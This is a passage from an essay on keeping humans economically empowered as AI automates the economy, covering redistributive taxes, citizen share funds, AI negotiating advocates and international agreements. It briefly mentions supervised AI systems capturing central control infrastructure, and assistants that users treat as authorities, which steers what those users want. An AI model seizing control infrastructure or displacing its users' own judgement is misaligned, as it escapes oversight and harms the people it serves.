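People who also saved part of their income could keep a share of the wealth. Suppose the funds own *x* dollars for every dollar that people own, the return is *r* and the tax rate is *t*. The funds grow at (1 − *t*)*r*. People earn *r* on their own dollar, because their own tax comes back to them, and receive *trx* from the funds. If they save half of this, the two fortunes grow at the same rate when

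½(1 + *tx*) = 1 − *t*.

People's share of all wealth then settles at *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), as long as the tax is below 50%.

| Tax on all returns, paid out to people | People's share of land if funds own everything | People's long-run share of wealth if they save half their income |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 11% |
| 20% | 60% | 25% |
| 30% | 72% | 43% |
| 50% | 86% | Approaches 100% |

These are ordinary tax rates, which is encouraging. It would be harder to keep collecting the tax and paying it out after people have lost their other sources of influence. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it to help close a budget gap. Alaskans could vote him out, but people in an automated economy might not have that power.

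Companies can also move their profits abroad. A tax on computing power is harder to avoid this way, because data centres are large and draw a lot of electricity. But each time chips become twice as efficient, a tax per unit of electricity raises half as much for the same work. Companies can also build new data centres in countries without the tax. Kulveit and colleagues regard taxes on AI revenue and limits on AI ownership as stopgaps, because the more these measures cost companies, the more reason companies have to evade them.

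### Giving people shares

A government could give people part of the companies instead of part of each year's income. If every company issued new shares equal to 3% of its existing ones each year and gave them to a citizens' fund, the fund would own half of every company after about 23 years. Faster growth would not shorten this time, so it might be far too long in an economy that doubled every year.

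Sweden tried something similar after the trade-union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed in the 1970s that large companies issue shares to funds controlled by workers. Business owners protested in the streets, parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983, and a later government abolished the funds. Shares in every citizen's name might be harder to take back, since more people would notice the loss.

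A law could also require every company to have an accountable human owner. Officials would trace each shareholding through funds and other companies until they reached a person, and would sell any shares that led to nobody. Britain already requires most companies to name anyone who holds more than 25% of their shares or votes, but this rule misses the owners of a company split equally among five people, since each holds only 20%.

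Even a perfect register could make people seem to have more control than they do. Two companies could each own 90% of the other, with people owning the remaining 10% of both. When the first company pays out a dollar, people get 10 cents and the second company gets 90. If the second pays that out too, people get another 9 cents, and so on until they have the whole dollar. On paper, people own everything, but they have only a tenth of the votes in each company, so they can't make either one pay out anything. A rule about human owners therefore has to cover votes as well as profits.

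### AI advocates

Owners and citizens would also need to keep up with companies that negotiate at machine speed. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that can represent people's interests faithfully. A delegate might challenge a bill, negotiate a lease or respond to a planning application that the person it represents would not have had time to read.

Cheap AI advocates might also reduce externalities. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing and everyone's rights were clear, people would bargain their way to an efficient result. Suppose a factory saves $50,000 a year by dumping waste in a river, which does $80 worth of harm to each of 1,000 households. Stopping would produce a net gain of $30,000. If each household needed $40 of a lawyer's time to reach a deal, the legal fees would total $40,000, more than the deal would gain. AI advocates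 at $1 per household would bring that total down to $1,000, making the deal worthwhile.

Who pays still depends on the law. If the households have a right to clean water, the factory would have to offer them $80,000 to dump its waste, so it stops. If the factory has a right to dump, the households have to pay it at least $50,000 to stop, and poor households may not have the money.

Each household would also gain by letting the others pay. An advocate that is honest with its client might still advise her to claim that she doesn't mind the smell. Requiring every household to sign the agreement prevents this, but it lets any household hold out for a special payment. Korinek and Balwit argue that resolving conflicts between individuals and society requires laws and norms as well as AI systems that obey their operators, and easier bargaining doesn't remove that need.

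The most serious objection is that richer people will have better AI advocates. In Anthropic's marketplace for personal belongings, people represented by weaker models got worse prices without noticing. Tomašev and colleagues expect the gap to widen if agents negotiate constantly, because a small advantage would apply to far more deals.

One proposal, based on the work of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, would give everyone the same amount of a special currency, which their AI agents could use to bid for shared resources such as computing time. The auction would be fair if, at the end, nobody preferred someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own. If two people wanted the same holiday room, for instance, one agent could give way in return for currency and spend it on something that mattered more to its client.

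Equal budgets don't make the agents equally skilled, as Tomašev and colleagues recognise, so a better agent could still get more for the same money. Publicly guaranteeing everyone a competent advocate, like a public defender in a criminal court, would complement equal budgets. One person might also claim a thousand budgets under false names, so the system would need proof that each account belonged to a different human. Some existing schemes scan people's irises, and others rely on acquaintances to vouch for them.

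Advocates could weaken their clients' judgement even while winning good deals. If an advocate tells its client what to want, it no longer represents her own wishes. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of conversations with AI assistants, found users who treated the assistant as an authority and apparently sent messages it had written about sensitive personal matters word for word. Among conversations that users had rated, the potential for such harm increased over time, though the researchers couldn't determine why.

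### Agreements to compete less

Critch wants mechanisms that let competitors cooperate, because bargaining over each harm leaves the pressure to automate in place. In the example of the two firms that could each keep or replace their managers, a firm gained $4 million by automating alone and $5 million by automating after its rival had. A charge of slightly more than $5 million on any firm that automated would therefore be enough to persuade both to keep their managers, even if they didn't trust each other.

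Some new laws slightly reduce this pressure by requiring all competitors to keep people involved. California's "No Robo Bosses Act", which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. From January 2027, businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also offer customers a human alternative to a chatbot, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). An employer could meet the first requirement by having a manager approve every dismissal in two seconds, so inspectors would need a test like the planted purchases to tell whether the manager was really deciding.

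Neither law restrains companies that operate elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues propose that countries agree on common safety standards, with inspections, so that dangerous agents have no safe haven. The agreement would have to include nearly all large economies. If countries with 90% of world output slowed their growth so that their output doubled every two years, while the remaining 10% doubled every year, the outsiders would catch up in a little over six years. Members could slow the outsiders by refusing to sell them advanced chips, but only until the outsiders could make their own.

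### The costs of slowing down and taking control

Slower growth has a real downside. An economy that grows at 5% a year for 20 years ends up about 40% as large as one that grows at 10%. People might still prefer the slower economy if they keep a larger share of its income. If they keep 60% of it, they are better off than in the faster economy unless they keep at least 24% there. But a larger share of income doesn't help patients who die waiting for a medicine that arrives ten years late.

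Central control could be a greater drawback. The people running a registry that can cancel any agent's identity could stop a runaway company within minutes, but they could also shut down a newspaper, an opposition party or a business that refused to pay a bribe, if these relied on agents. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the AI systems being supervised, might capture the central infrastructure and use it as a weapon. The managers of a citizens' fund that owned half of every company would face a similar temptation to misuse their power.

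Such a controller could be worse than the drift it prevents if it is harder to reverse. A gradual loss of income leaves time for elections and new laws, but a government that controlled everybody's agents might prevent both. This favours measures that leave power with many people, such as direct payments and personal shares, over measures that need a single body to approve every transaction. The argument is weaker if change is very fast, because many separate owners might not act in time.

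Dividing the emergency powers would reduce the danger. Suppose five separate bodies vote on whether to freeze a company's agents, and each decides wrongly in 10% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in fewer than 1% of cases. Five bodies that all answered to one president, or relied on the same AI model, would offer little more protection than one.
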